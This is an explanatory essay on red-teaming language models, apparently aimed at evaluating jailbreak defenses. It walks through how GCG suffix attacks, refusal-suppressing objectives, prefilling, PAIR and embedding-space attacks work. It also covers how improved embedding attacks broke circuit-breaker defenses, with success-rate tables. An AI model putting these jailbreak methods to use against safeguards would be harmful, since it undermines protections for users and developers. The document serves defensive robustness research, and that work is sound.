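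A simpler version of the same idea survived the 2026 tests on keeping secrets. Ordinary program code checked each reply before the user saw it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This task is unusually easy to defend because the exact secrets are known in advance. Harmful answers and unwanted emails can take many forms, and recognising them generally requires another model, which the attacker can also try to fool.

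## What changes when the input is text instead of pixels?

An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, the way they can brighten a pixel slightly. A language model converts each token in its fixed vocabulary to a vector called an embedding. The loss has a gradient at every embedding, just as it does at every pixel value. But only a limited set of points in the embedding space correspond to tokens (32,000 for Llama 2), and an attacker who sends text can use only those. The gradient describes how the loss changes very close to the current token's embedding, where there is usually no other token.

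Several of the warning signs depend on the assumption that gradient-guided search normally works well. If gradients are a poor guide on every language model, with or without a defense, then a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that the defense masks gradients.

### How GCG works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG as a way to jailbreak models whose weights the attacker has. The attacker leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a string of tokens after it, known as a suffix. They also choose a target string, which is the opening of a compliant answer: a phrase that agrees to help and repeats the request. The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its reply with that phrase:

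$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y_1, \dots, y_H \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ are the tokens of the target string. GCG then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each position in the suffix. To do this, the program writes the current token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, containing a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. Looking up a row in a table has no derivative, but multiplication does. The result is one number per vocabulary token, which serves as a rough forecast of the loss if that token took the position.
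2. For each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative numbers. Zou and colleagues used $k = 256$.
3. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlists, run the model on each of the resulting prompts, and compute the actual loss.
4. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss.

Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 rounds with a suffix of 20 tokens. With Llama 2's vocabulary, each round has 640,000 possible single-token swaps. The shortlists reduce these to 5,120, and GCG tests 512 of them. The search is greedy because it takes the best swap it finds in each round, even if a different one would lead to a better suffix later. As published, it makes that swap even when all 512 candidates are worse than the current suffix.

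GCG uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test, and newer variants do the same. For example, the variant in *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) starts with many short searches instead of one long one, but still evaluates each candidate with the full loss.

How the attacker organises the search can matter as much as the gradient. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an older attack, using the same kind of gradient and the same number of candidates per round for both. AutoPrompt picks one position in each round and tests swaps only there, whereas GCG tests swaps across all positions. When the task was to make a model output an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded in 25% of cases on Vicuna 7B and 3% on Llama 2 7B, while GCG succeeded in 88% and 57%. A tester who had only AutoPrompt would have found Llama 2 almost perfectly secure on this task because of AutoPrompt's search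 method, not its gradient.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

The forecast in GCG's first step is a first-order estimate, which treats the loss as a straight line through the current point. If the current token $a$ has embedding $e_a$ and the attacker replaces it with token $b$, the estimated change in the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(e_b) - \mathcal{L}(e_a) \approx (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_e \mathcal{L}(e_a).$$

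The one-hot gradient gives $e_b^\top \nabla_e \mathcal{L}(e_a)$ and omits the term $-e_a^\top \nabla_e \mathcal{L}(e_a)$. The omitted term is the same for every candidate at a given position, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

PGD relies on the same kind of linear estimate for images, but the attacker can keep each step small enough for the estimate to be accurate. In text, the attacker has to replace one token with another, so the step can't be smaller than the distance between them.

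Suppose that embeddings have only one dimension. The current token is at 0, two other tokens are at 1 and 3, and the loss is $(e-1)^2$, where $e$ is the embedding. The gradient at 0 is $2(0-1) = -2$, so the estimated change in loss is $1 \times (-2) = -2$ for switching to the token at 1 and $3 \times (-2) = -6$ for switching to the token at 3. The true changes are $0 - 1 = -1$ and $4 - 1 = +3$. The token at 3 has the lower estimate but raises the loss, even though the gradient is exactly right and no defense has masked it.

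An attacker who could take small steps would easily minimize this loss. For a step of 0.1, the estimated change is −0.2 and the true change is −0.19, and ten such steps reach the minimum.

GCG can often correct such mistakes by computing actual losses. If both tokens are on the shortlist and GCG tests both, it chooses the token at 1. But if the shortlist held only one token, GCG would move to 3. The gradient there is 4, so the estimated changes are −8 for the token at 1 and −12 for the token at 0, and GCG would go back to 0. However many rounds it ran, it would alternate between 0 and 3 without trying the token at 1, which solves the problem.

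Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so the direction of a swap matters as well as its length. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, point out that GCG ranks tokens by multiplying the swap's length by how well its direction agrees with the negative gradient, so a distant token can outrank a nearby one that lies in a better direction. Their attack first keeps the tokens with the best directions, and only then takes length into account.

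### How well the estimate predicts real swaps

In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked the tokens on GCG's shortlist for 640 samples by their gradient scores, which estimate the change in the loss, and by the true change. The concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.044. It rose to 0.285 when they added a distance penalty to the gradient score, as expected if long jumps cause much of the error.

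In a revised version of the paper that covers models released up to February 2026, the attack with this penalty needed 32,000 evaluations per request, compared with 256,000 for GCG, and reached an average ASR of 78.1% on five open models. The distance penalty isn't solely responsible for these results, because the attack also draws more often from the top of the shortlist and avoids testing the same suffix twice.

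The gradient could still be useful even if the coefficient is near zero, because Li and colleagues only compared tokens that were already on the shortlist. The gradient might separate those few hundred tokens from the rest of the vocabulary well but rank them poorly.

Some evidence for this comes from a different task, finding text that strongly activates a particular internal feature of a model. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used GCG to do this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. On a shortlist of 1,024 tokens, those with the best gradient scores were hardly more likely to improve the result than those with the worst, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When tokens were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones also produced more improvements. The gradient still missed many good swaps, and it ranked punctuation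 and formatting tokens last even when they helped. The gradient may be more or less useful for jailbreaks, because many different strings can jailbreak a model, whereas some of these features respond to a single word.

These results suggest that token gradients contain a weak signal. They fit reasonably well with the comparison by Pandya and colleagues, in which gradient-guided shortlists did almost no better than random ones.

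To measure the gradient's contribution, a tester has to give the random search the same number of trials. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares gradient-guided tokens with random ones, but gives them unequal trials. For each position, the attack shortlists 50 tokens by gradient, tests them directly, and keeps whichever damages the model's predictions most. The control tries only one random token in the same position, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of testing 50 tokens.

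### Gradients in the embedding space

The gradient is much more useful when the attacker doesn't have to end up at a real token. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker changes the embeddings directly, and the result need not correspond to any text. This requires control over the model's internal computation, so it isn't available to someone who can only type a prompt. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, ran such attacks on requests from HarmBench, using the fast gradient sign method for one step and PGD for more:

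| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 16.5% | 32.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24.5% | 31.0% | 59.9% | 72.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.6% | 39.3% | 41.4% | 49.3% |

The success rate rises with the number of steps on all three models, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained image network. Ciosek and colleagues also tried an approximate gradient that takes less compute, which they predicted from the model's internal state with a linear formula. With this gradient, the attack on Qwen3 4B succeeded 6.8% of the time with one step and 3.9% with ten. The difference is within the margin of error, but the extra steps didn't help. So when the attacker can move continuously, good and bad gradients produce visibly different results, and comparing one step with many still makes sense.

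A successful vector is hard to convert back to text. The obvious method is to replace each optimised vector with the embedding of the nearest token. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that this consistently failed for an attack that makes a model keep reasoning until it reaches its output limit. The nearest token's embedding was often too far from the optimised vector for the attack to still work. Nasr and colleagues likewise describe gradient attacks on text as brittle because of this conversion.

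The conversion sometimes works. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) added a penalty that pulls the optimised vectors towards the average token embedding, since most real tokens lie near it. After conversion to the nearest tokens, their suffixes succeeded on 31.5% of 200 requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 10% for GCG in the same test. A similar attack without the penalty succeeded on 5%.

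A tester who breaks a defense with arbitrary embedding vectors has shown that the model can still produce the unwanted output and that following its gradients leads to it. This doesn't guarantee that an attacker can get the same output with a text prompt.

### The I²-GCG ablation

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) went further with I²-GCG, a version of GCG that doesn't use gradients to choose which tokens to test. It still swaps one token at a time and keeps the best result. The attack cut refusal rates to between 0% and 2% for four deterministic defenses, but did far worse against randomised ones.

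In a revision of the paper, Chen and colleagues tested which parts of the attack mattered. They attacked Llama 3 8B behind a perplexity filter, using 50 requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues assembled. The reference version ran for 100 steps with up to 512 candidates per step, and each variant changed one thing. They repeated every test with three random seeds:

| Version of the attack | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean ASR |
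|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-step reference | 90% | 88% | 86% | 88.0% |
| Gradient-based token selection restored | 42% | 82% | 4% | 42.7% |
| Same initial suffix for every request | 46% | 32% | 30% | 36.0% |
| Tokenisation not matched | 16% | 4% | 8% | 9.3% |
| Defense left out of the objective | 2% | 0% | 22% | 8.0% |
| Up to 500 steps | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

Leaving the defense out of the objective caused the largest loss. The reference attack runs each candidate through the filter and the model together, so a suffix that the filter blocks gets a bad score. In the variant, the suffix is optimised on the model alone and is tested against the filter only at the end, like the unadapted strings that Zhan and colleagues tested.

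Mismatched tokenisation weakened attacks nearly as much. GCG and its relatives optimise a list of tokens, but a user sends text, which the model's tokeniser may split into different tokens. If an attack places the tokens "un" and "der" next to each other, the text reads "under", which the tokeniser may turn into a single token. An extra space between the request and the suffix can also change the tokens. The model then receives a different input from the one the attacker optimised. Chen and colleagues had to write separate code for each model to prevent this.

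A tokenisation mismatch in the tester's code can look like gradient masking. It doesn't affect attackers who work with ordinary text, such as a person typing prompts. A tester with this bug could therefore measure a 9% success rate for a white-box attack and a much higher rate for a black-box attack on the same defense. A black-box attack outperforming a white-box one is a classic warning sign of gradient masking, but here the bug would be the cause.

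Restoring the gradient lowered the success rate by 45 points on average, but the size of this drop is uncertain. The three seeds gave 42%, 82% and 4%, so the standard error of the mean is about 23 points, and the best seed came close to the reference version. The requests within a run also aren't independent, because I²-GCG starts each request from the previous request's suffix. A bad suffix early on could therefore worsen the results for the rest of the run. This may explain why results varied much less when every request started from the same suffix, although that version did worse on average.

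The choice of defense also makes the result hard to interpret. A perplexity filter either blocks a prompt or lets it through, so its output jumps at a threshold and has no useful derivative. The attack's gradient therefore comes only from the model behind the filter and doesn't reflect what the filter will block. It may well steer the attack toward improbable tokens, which the filter then blocks. In that case, the filter has shattered the gradient in the sense of Athalye and colleagues, and the attack does better without the gradient for the same reason that gradient-free attacks did better on some image defenses.

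Alternatively, gradient-based selection might do just as badly on Llama 3 without any filter, in which case the cause would be the text input and not the defense. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that the gradient contributes little to GCG, but their ablation doesn't include the unfiltered model, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### No agreed limit on the attacker

For an image classifier, the right answer depends on the image. Replacing a cat with a dog isn't an attack, because the classifier should then answer "dog". Researchers therefore limited how much an attacker could change each pixel. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that jailbreaks have no comparable limit. The developer wants the model to avoid producing harmful content whatever the input, so nearly any input is a legitimate attempt. Trivial exceptions include asking a model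 to repeat harmful text that the attacker has supplied.

Two of the warning signs depend on a distance bound: success that doesn't rise with a larger bound, and an unbounded attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time. For text, testers can limit the number of tokens instead. With images, a larger bound includes every input that a smaller one allows, but a larger token limit may not. GCG as published uses a fixed suffix length, and the suffixes of exactly 25 tokens don't include those of exactly 20. The five additional tokens can also change the effect of the others, so a small drop in success with a longer suffix wouldn't necessarily be a warning sign. To make the larger limit include the smaller one, a tester would have to allow any length up to 25 tokens.

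The expectation of 100% success has a similar problem. For images, a successful input must exist, but a given language model may have no jailbreak for a given request. A model that refused every request would have no jailbreaks at all, though it would also be useless.

Testers also have to decide where the attacker may add text. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests with the optimised tokens either before or after the request, and used GPT-4 as the judge. On Qwen2.5 7B, tokens before the request succeeded 60% of the time and tokens after it 45%. On Mistral 7B, tokens after the request did better, succeeding 94% of the time compared with 71% for tokens before it. On Vicuna 7B, tokens that GCG had optimised to go before the request worked on 83% of requests, and on 99% when Eddoubi and colleagues also tried the same tokens at the end. None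 of these models had an added defense, and the differences come entirely from where the tokens were placed, which many evaluations treat as a detail.

### A target string is only a proxy for harm

An attacker can raise an image classifier's loss until it gets the label wrong, but nobody has a formula for whether an answer is harmful. Zou and colleagues decided against using a complete harmful answer as the target because a request has many possible harmful answers, and the model may be more likely to produce a different one. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a single suffix that works for many. As a compromise, they targeted an opening phrase that agrees to the request, since a model that has begun to agree will usually continue. The phrase has to repeat the request, because otherwise the suffix could get the model to begin with an agreeable word by changing the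 subject.

GCG searches for a suffix that makes a target string likely, but a model may produce that string and still not comply. Xu and colleagues describe replies that open with the target string and then refuse, and others that look harmful but aren't, such as code that names a dangerous function and then implements it safely. The loss is already low in these cases, so it gives GCG little signal for improving the suffix. Another suffix might make the model comply in different words, and GCG would pass over it because the probability of the target string is still small.

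Xu and colleagues changed the loss to deal with the first problem. They collect typical refusals from the model and make them less likely to follow the target string:

$$\mathcal{L}_1(x) = -\log p(y \mid x) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x, y).$$

Here $y$ is the target string, $r$ is one of the refusals, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the second term. When the model's reply begins with something close to the target, the attack switches to a second loss, which penalises the harmless continuation the model has just produced. This pushes the search towards other continuations, which may also be harmless.

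With this loss and the new token ranking, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests to Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded on 98%, 54% and 92%, respectively. I-GCG, an earlier variant that uses different target strings among other changes, also reached 100% on all three. Llama 2 therefore wasn't robust on the 46% of requests where GCG failed. The attacks differ in several ways, so the objective may account for only part of the improvement.

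Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that GCG's attacks avoided a refusal much more often than they produced a harmful reply. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, 93.3% of the attacks produced a reply with no standard refusal phrase, but GPT-4o judged only 62.6% of the replies harmful. Errors by GPT-4o may explain some of this gap.

### Rewording lies outside the search

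GCG changes only the suffix, so an attacker who rewords the request can try inputs that GCG can't reach. Zou and colleagues tried this with the requests on which their suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5. One researcher kept the suffixes in place, spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and got the model to comply with nearly all the requests. This was an informal test by one person on a 2023 model, but it found successful inputs that the suffix search couldn't have found, however good its gradients were.

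Letting GCG edit the request would only partly solve this. Suppose an attacker wants to turn "How do I boil an egg?" into "What's the best method for cooking eggs in water?" Nearly every token has to change, and most of the strings along the way are nonsense. GCG changes one token per round and keeps the swap with the lowest loss, so it would reach the second sentence only if every intermediate string had a lower loss than the alternatives it tested. PGD doesn't have this problem with images, because it changes all the pixels at once and each intermediate picture still shows nearly the same thing.

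Rando and colleagues list other methods that are hard to express as token swaps, including assigning the model a persona, spreading a request over several turns of a conversation, and using techniques from social engineering. If one of these defeats a defense that resisted GCG, the defense may have masked its gradients, but the more ordinary explanation is that the two attacks searched different sets of prompts.

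### Two arguments that evaluation has become harder

Two position papers argue from differences like these that research on language models is in a worse state than research on image classifiers was. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) compare the two fields point by point in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Image researchers had clear objectives, manageable though incomplete limits on the attacker, generally reliable attacks, and full access to most of the models they studied. Language model researchers often work with vague definitions of harm, no limits on the attacker, weak automated attacks, and proprietary models that they can't inspect.

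Schwinn and colleagues discuss two checks from the image domain, which test whether an attack does better with a larger computational budget and whether it always succeeds with no distortion limit. They argue that such checks are difficult to apply to language models and may need rethinking, because even unlimited attacks can't break the models without a lot of manual work. Automated attacks on undefended language models typically succeeded well below 100% of the time, whereas white-box attacks could completely break undefended image classifiers of any size. Schwinn and colleagues therefore suspect that current evaluations overestimate robustness.

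Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, divide the difficulties into defining, solving and evaluating the problem. The definition of harm is subjective. The search for attacks is so inefficient that they call it "close to random search". Evaluation relies on other language models as judges, and companies change their proprietary models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat the experiments. In image research, by contrast, they say an evaluator only had to make sure that the gradient was smooth and that following it led to adversarial examples.

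The first half of that condition may hold for a language model while the second fails, as in the example with tokens at 0, 1 and 3. The measurements by Li and colleagues and by Cardoso and colleagues support the comparison with random search, although the gradient seems to help find some of the best swaps. A nearly useless gradient may be normal for text, whereas image researchers could usually treat a useless gradient as a fault in the defense or the attack.

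Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could fail to produce meaningful progress. Schwinn and colleagues are more hopeful and recommend studying narrower problems, such as one type of harm at a time on open models that everyone can test. This would make results easier to compare and reproduce. But a defense could do well on a narrow problem, such as suffixes of 20 tokens, and still fail when somebody rewords the request.

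Newer attacks have weakened one part of the case, the claim by Schwinn and colleagues that automated attacks couldn't reliably break even undefended models. The attack by Xu and colleagues succeeded on every request to three undefended models, and I²-GCG succeeded 99.3% of the time on Llama 3 8B with a filter in place. These are small models from 2023 and 2024. On Qwen3.5 4B, released in 2026, the attack by Li and colleagues succeeded 88.7% of the time.

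For small open models, then, a tester can again start with an attack that breaks nearly everything on the bare model. If the same attack fails when the defense is in place, the tester can investigate what the defense changed. Testers don't yet have this starting point for larger models. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with no added defense, and GPT-4o judged only 4.0% of the results harmful. They used less than a tenth of GCG's usual number of evaluations, so the figure probably understates what a full run would achieve. An equally low figure for a defended version of that model would be very weak evidence that the defense works.

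## How can a tester check that the attack itself works?

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is too weak to find the inputs that defeat it. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) had to choose between these explanations for Vicuna, an open chat model fine-tuned by its developers to avoid toxic output. They ran two existing white-box text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which tried to make the model output a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. Each attack could add 30 tokens to the conversation. When the tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna and GBDA 1%. On GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, the rates were 84% and 16%. A tester could easily have attributed the difference to Vicuna's fine-tuning.

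A tester can check the attack by running it on a problem known to have a solution, or by dropping the requirement that it produce real text. Without that requirement, the attack should nearly always succeed.

### Test cases with a known answer

To build their test cases, Carlini and colleagues took short pieces of text from Wikipedia, put a huge number of different token sequences in front of each one, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. When there were too many possible sequences to try them all, they sampled a million. They started with prompts because if they had chosen an output first, they might never have found a prompt that produces it, even by brute force.

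Some pieces of text have almost the same continuation whatever comes before them. After "Barack", GPT-2 nearly always produces "Obama". But if the preceding text is "The first name [", the likely next token is a closing bracket. Carlini and colleagues made such rare outputs the targets, choosing ones with a probability of about one in a million. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the target, even a different one from the sequence found by brute force. The attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens, depending on the test set. To make the task easier, Carlini and colleagues also ran the attacks with up to ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed:

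| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Every case had a solution, so any failure was due to the attack. ARCA failed in nearly nine in ten cases, on a small model with no defense. Its low success rate on Vicuna was therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would break such models. GCG, which appeared the same year, did so, jailbreaking Vicuna 7B on 98% of requests in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. ARCA was tested on producing toxic phrases and GCG on getting answers to harmful requests, so the results aren't directly comparable, but ARCA's weakness was clearly a large part of the reason for its low success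 rate on Vicuna.

### Planted examples in image classifiers

The idea comes from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), which compares the evaluation of a defense to a proof. An error in a proof removes the reason to believe the theorem, even though it doesn't show that the theorem is false. Likewise, someone who doubts a defense shouldn't have to break it, only to show that the attack used in the evaluation would have missed a weakness.

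Their test plants adversarial examples in the defended classifier. For each image, the tester

1. samples some points well inside the distortion bound and others exactly on its edge,
2. runs all of them through the defended network, stopping before the last layer,
3. trains a new last layer to answer "inside" for the first group and "edge" for the second, and
4. attacks the resulting classifier, starting from the original image, with the attack from the original evaluation.

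The original image counts as "inside". The new layer must classify every sampled point correctly, or the tester skips the image. If it does, each edge point is an adversarial example within the bound. Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to find an adversarial example for at least 95% of images.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, and the original attacks failed it for eleven. Two of the thirteen had not been broken before. For one of these, the original attack found an adversarial example in the test only 4% of the time. They found in the code that some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. After they froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test every time, and the defense's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

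The other unbroken defense used a detector. If the detector rarely reacts to the planted examples, an attack that ignores it can still pass the regular test. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack must find a planted example that sets off the detector. The original attack on this defense succeeded in 26% of cases on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one, because it targeted only the classifier. An attack that took the detector into account reached 99% and reduced the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

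### What a known-answer test can miss

Two flawed evaluations passed the image test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the label the classifier had predicted, even when that label was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't expose this error because the classifier it builds never starts with a wrong answer. In the other, the test was too easy, and random points within the bound succeeded for more than 75% of images. The test also erred in the other direction, scoring four of the improved attacks below 95% even though they had already broken their defenses. A low score means that a better attack exists, but a tester can't tell from it whether the defense has been broken or can be.

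A random search with the same number of trials helps show how hard a test is. In the text version, where one sequence in a million works, trying 256,000 random sequences (as many as a full GCG run evaluates) succeeds about 23% of the time. An attack that scored 23% with that budget would have gained nothing from its gradients. A score of 90% would be impressive, but only for solutions about this common. Brute force can't produce test cases in which one sequence in a trillion works, and a well-defended model's jailbreaks may be at least that rare.

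The text version is also less able to detect gradient masking, because it doesn't run the attack on the defended model. In the image test, Zimmermann and colleagues kept every layer of the defended network except the last, so anything in the remaining layers that spoils the gradient also hinders the attack during the test. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2, because brute force on larger models took too much computation. Their test can expose an attack that is weak in general, but not one that works well on ordinary models and fails because a particular defense masks the gradients.

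A tester could partly fix this by searching for rare, harmless outputs on the defended model itself. A million evaluations take about as much compute as four full GCG runs, which is feasible for a small open model. But many defenses are meant to leave harmless outputs alone, so an attack might pass this test and still get useless gradients when the target is harmful. Circuit breaker training, for instance, explicitly penalises changes to how the model processes ordinary conversations.

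### Why embedding-space attacks should nearly always succeed

For image classifiers, one warning sign is an attack that fails to reach 100% success even with no limit on distortion. The closest equivalent for text is an embedding-space attack with no limit on how far the vectors may move. This attack can use gradient descent to minimise the same loss as GCG. Each embedding in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a suffix of 20 positions gives the attacker 81,920 numbers to adjust to make one short opening phrase likely.

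Every text suffix is also a point in the embedding space, so the best embedding-space attack can't do worse than the best text attack with the same number of positions. But nothing guarantees that it will succeed 100% of the time, because there may be no set of vectors that makes a given model comply. An attack on an image classifier does have that guarantee if it can change the image without limit, because it can replace the image with one from another class, such as a photograph of a dog.

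The expectation is based on experience instead. Carlini and colleagues attacked chat models that accept pictures. These models convert an image into vectors and process them alongside the text embeddings. Adjusting the pixels with PGD for up to 500 steps, with an arbitrarily large bound, produced the chosen toxic output every time on all four models tested. One of the models, Mini GPT-4, contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged. Text attacks had failed on Vicuna more than 90% of the time, but the same kind of target was easy to reach with continuous inputs.

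More recent attacks on undefended models often have success rates far below 100%. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested two embedding-space attacks on four open chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and no added defense. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged the reply harmful. An older attack, which appends optimised vectors to the request, succeeded between 17% and 49% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. The paper's own attack, which adjusts the embeddings of the request itself, succeeded between 38% and 79% of the time.

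Part of the shortfall comes from what the attacks optimise. On Llama 3.2 3B, the older attack produced replies without a standard refusal phrase for 82.7% of AdvBench requests, but both judges found harm in only 18.1%. The vectors evidently got the model past its refusal, but often without producing a useful answer. The choice of target string also made a large difference. Li and colleagues tried up to four target strings per request, moving to the next only when the reply still contained a refusal phrase. On Llama 2 7B, the share of AdvBench replies without a refusal phrase rose from 21.7% after the first target to 59.6% after the fourth. Some of this gain may come from having more attempts.

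An embedding-space success rate below 100% is only a weak warning by itself. The tester also needs the same attack's success rate on the undefended model, with the same budget and judge. If the attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time there and 10% of the time on the defended model, either the defense has a real effect even against this very strong attacker, or successful attacks still exist and the defense has only made them harder for the optimiser to find.

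Embedding-space attacks are also a useful check for only some defenses. They use vectors that correspond to no text, so a text filter or paraphraser has no input to work on. Of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, these attacks are informative mainly about those that changed the model's weights.

### How circuit breakers work

The best-documented use of this sign on a language model concerns circuit breakers. Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed this defense in June 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Zou had also been the lead author of the GCG paper. Safety training usually teaches a model to begin with a refusal, but the model can still produce the harmful answer if an attacker gets past that opening. Circuit breakers are meant to act later, by disrupting the internal computation that produces harmful text, whatever the prompt.

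As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector for every token, called a representation. The training compares representations in the original model with those in the copy under training. It uses one set of texts with harmful content and another of ordinary conversations, to which the team added examples of proper refusals for Llama 3. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(r_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, r_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + c_r \,\lVert r_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - r_{\text{new}}(x_r)\rVert_2,$$

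where $x_s$ is a harmful text, $x_r$ an ordinary one, and $r_{\text{orig}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the representations in the two models. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the representations of harmful text away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it, and gives no reward for turning them further. The second term keeps the representations of ordinary text where they were. The weight $c_s$ starts high and falls during training while $c_r$ rises from zero. The whole procedure took 150 steps on two layers of the network, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

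When the first term is at its minimum, the model's later layers receive vectors unlike those they normally use to continue a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues argued that this makes the defense independent of the attack, because the training uses no attack prompts. The argument depends on the assumption that every route to a harmful answer passes through representations like those the training texts produce. Their tests on separate categories of harm suggest that this assumption is only partly true, because protection was strongest for the categories used in training and weaker for less similar ones.

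### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the defense on HarmBench with nine attacks, as well as with the plain requests. Compliance fell from an average of 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. Scores on general ability tests barely changed, although Llama 3 refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests instead of 2.2%. Four of the attacks are enough to show the pattern:

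| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding space | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

PAIR is a gradient-free attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the target model's reply and lets the target model continue.

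Zou and colleagues described the embedding-space attack as unrealistically strong and treated it as a stand-in for the worst case. But the 9.6% figure is the success rate of one particular optimiser. It would show that text attacks can hardly do better, and that the defense is a breakthrough, only if it were also the best an attacker could do with arbitrary vectors. The results for the undefended models already gave reason to doubt that, because the same attack missed 8% of the requests to Mistral and 20% of those to Llama 3. PAIR also did better than the embedding-space attack against the defended Mistral. The two attacks search different inputs, since PAIR rewords the request and the embedding-space attack only adds vectors to it, but it would be odd if an attacker with unlimited vectors were weaker.

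### Raising the success rate to 100%

The following month, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) attacked the two defended models again in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They cited the image researchers' rule that unconstrained attacks should always succeed. They noted that the rule might not apply directly to language models, but the reported attack success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% were low enough to make them suspicious.

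They made three changes without tuning any of them, starting with the optimiser. The original attack used ordinary gradient descent, which moves each number in proportion to its gradient, and they found it very sensitive to the step size. They switched to signed gradient descent, which moves every number by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction, as the fast gradient sign method does for pixels.

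The second change was to start the attack from an ordinary sentence. The original attack started from the embeddings of a row of "x" characters. Schwinn and Geisler noticed that the model often produced the target string but then went on to write more x's, so the judge counted a failure even though the loss was low. The new starting point solved this problem.

The third change was to judge 20 replies, one generated after every five steps, instead of a single reply at the end. A request counted as broken if any of the 20 was harmful.

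| Embedding-space attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

Schwinn and Geisler used the original code and HarmBench's judge. They also read 20 replies for both models that the judge had marked harmful. One wasn't, but other replies to the same request were. Of 20 replies the judge had marked safe, three were harmful. The 100% success rate is therefore probably accurate. The new attack also reached 100% on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and an older Mistral 7B, none of which had circuit breakers. The original attack had failed this comparison, and the new attack is suitable for the test because it passed.

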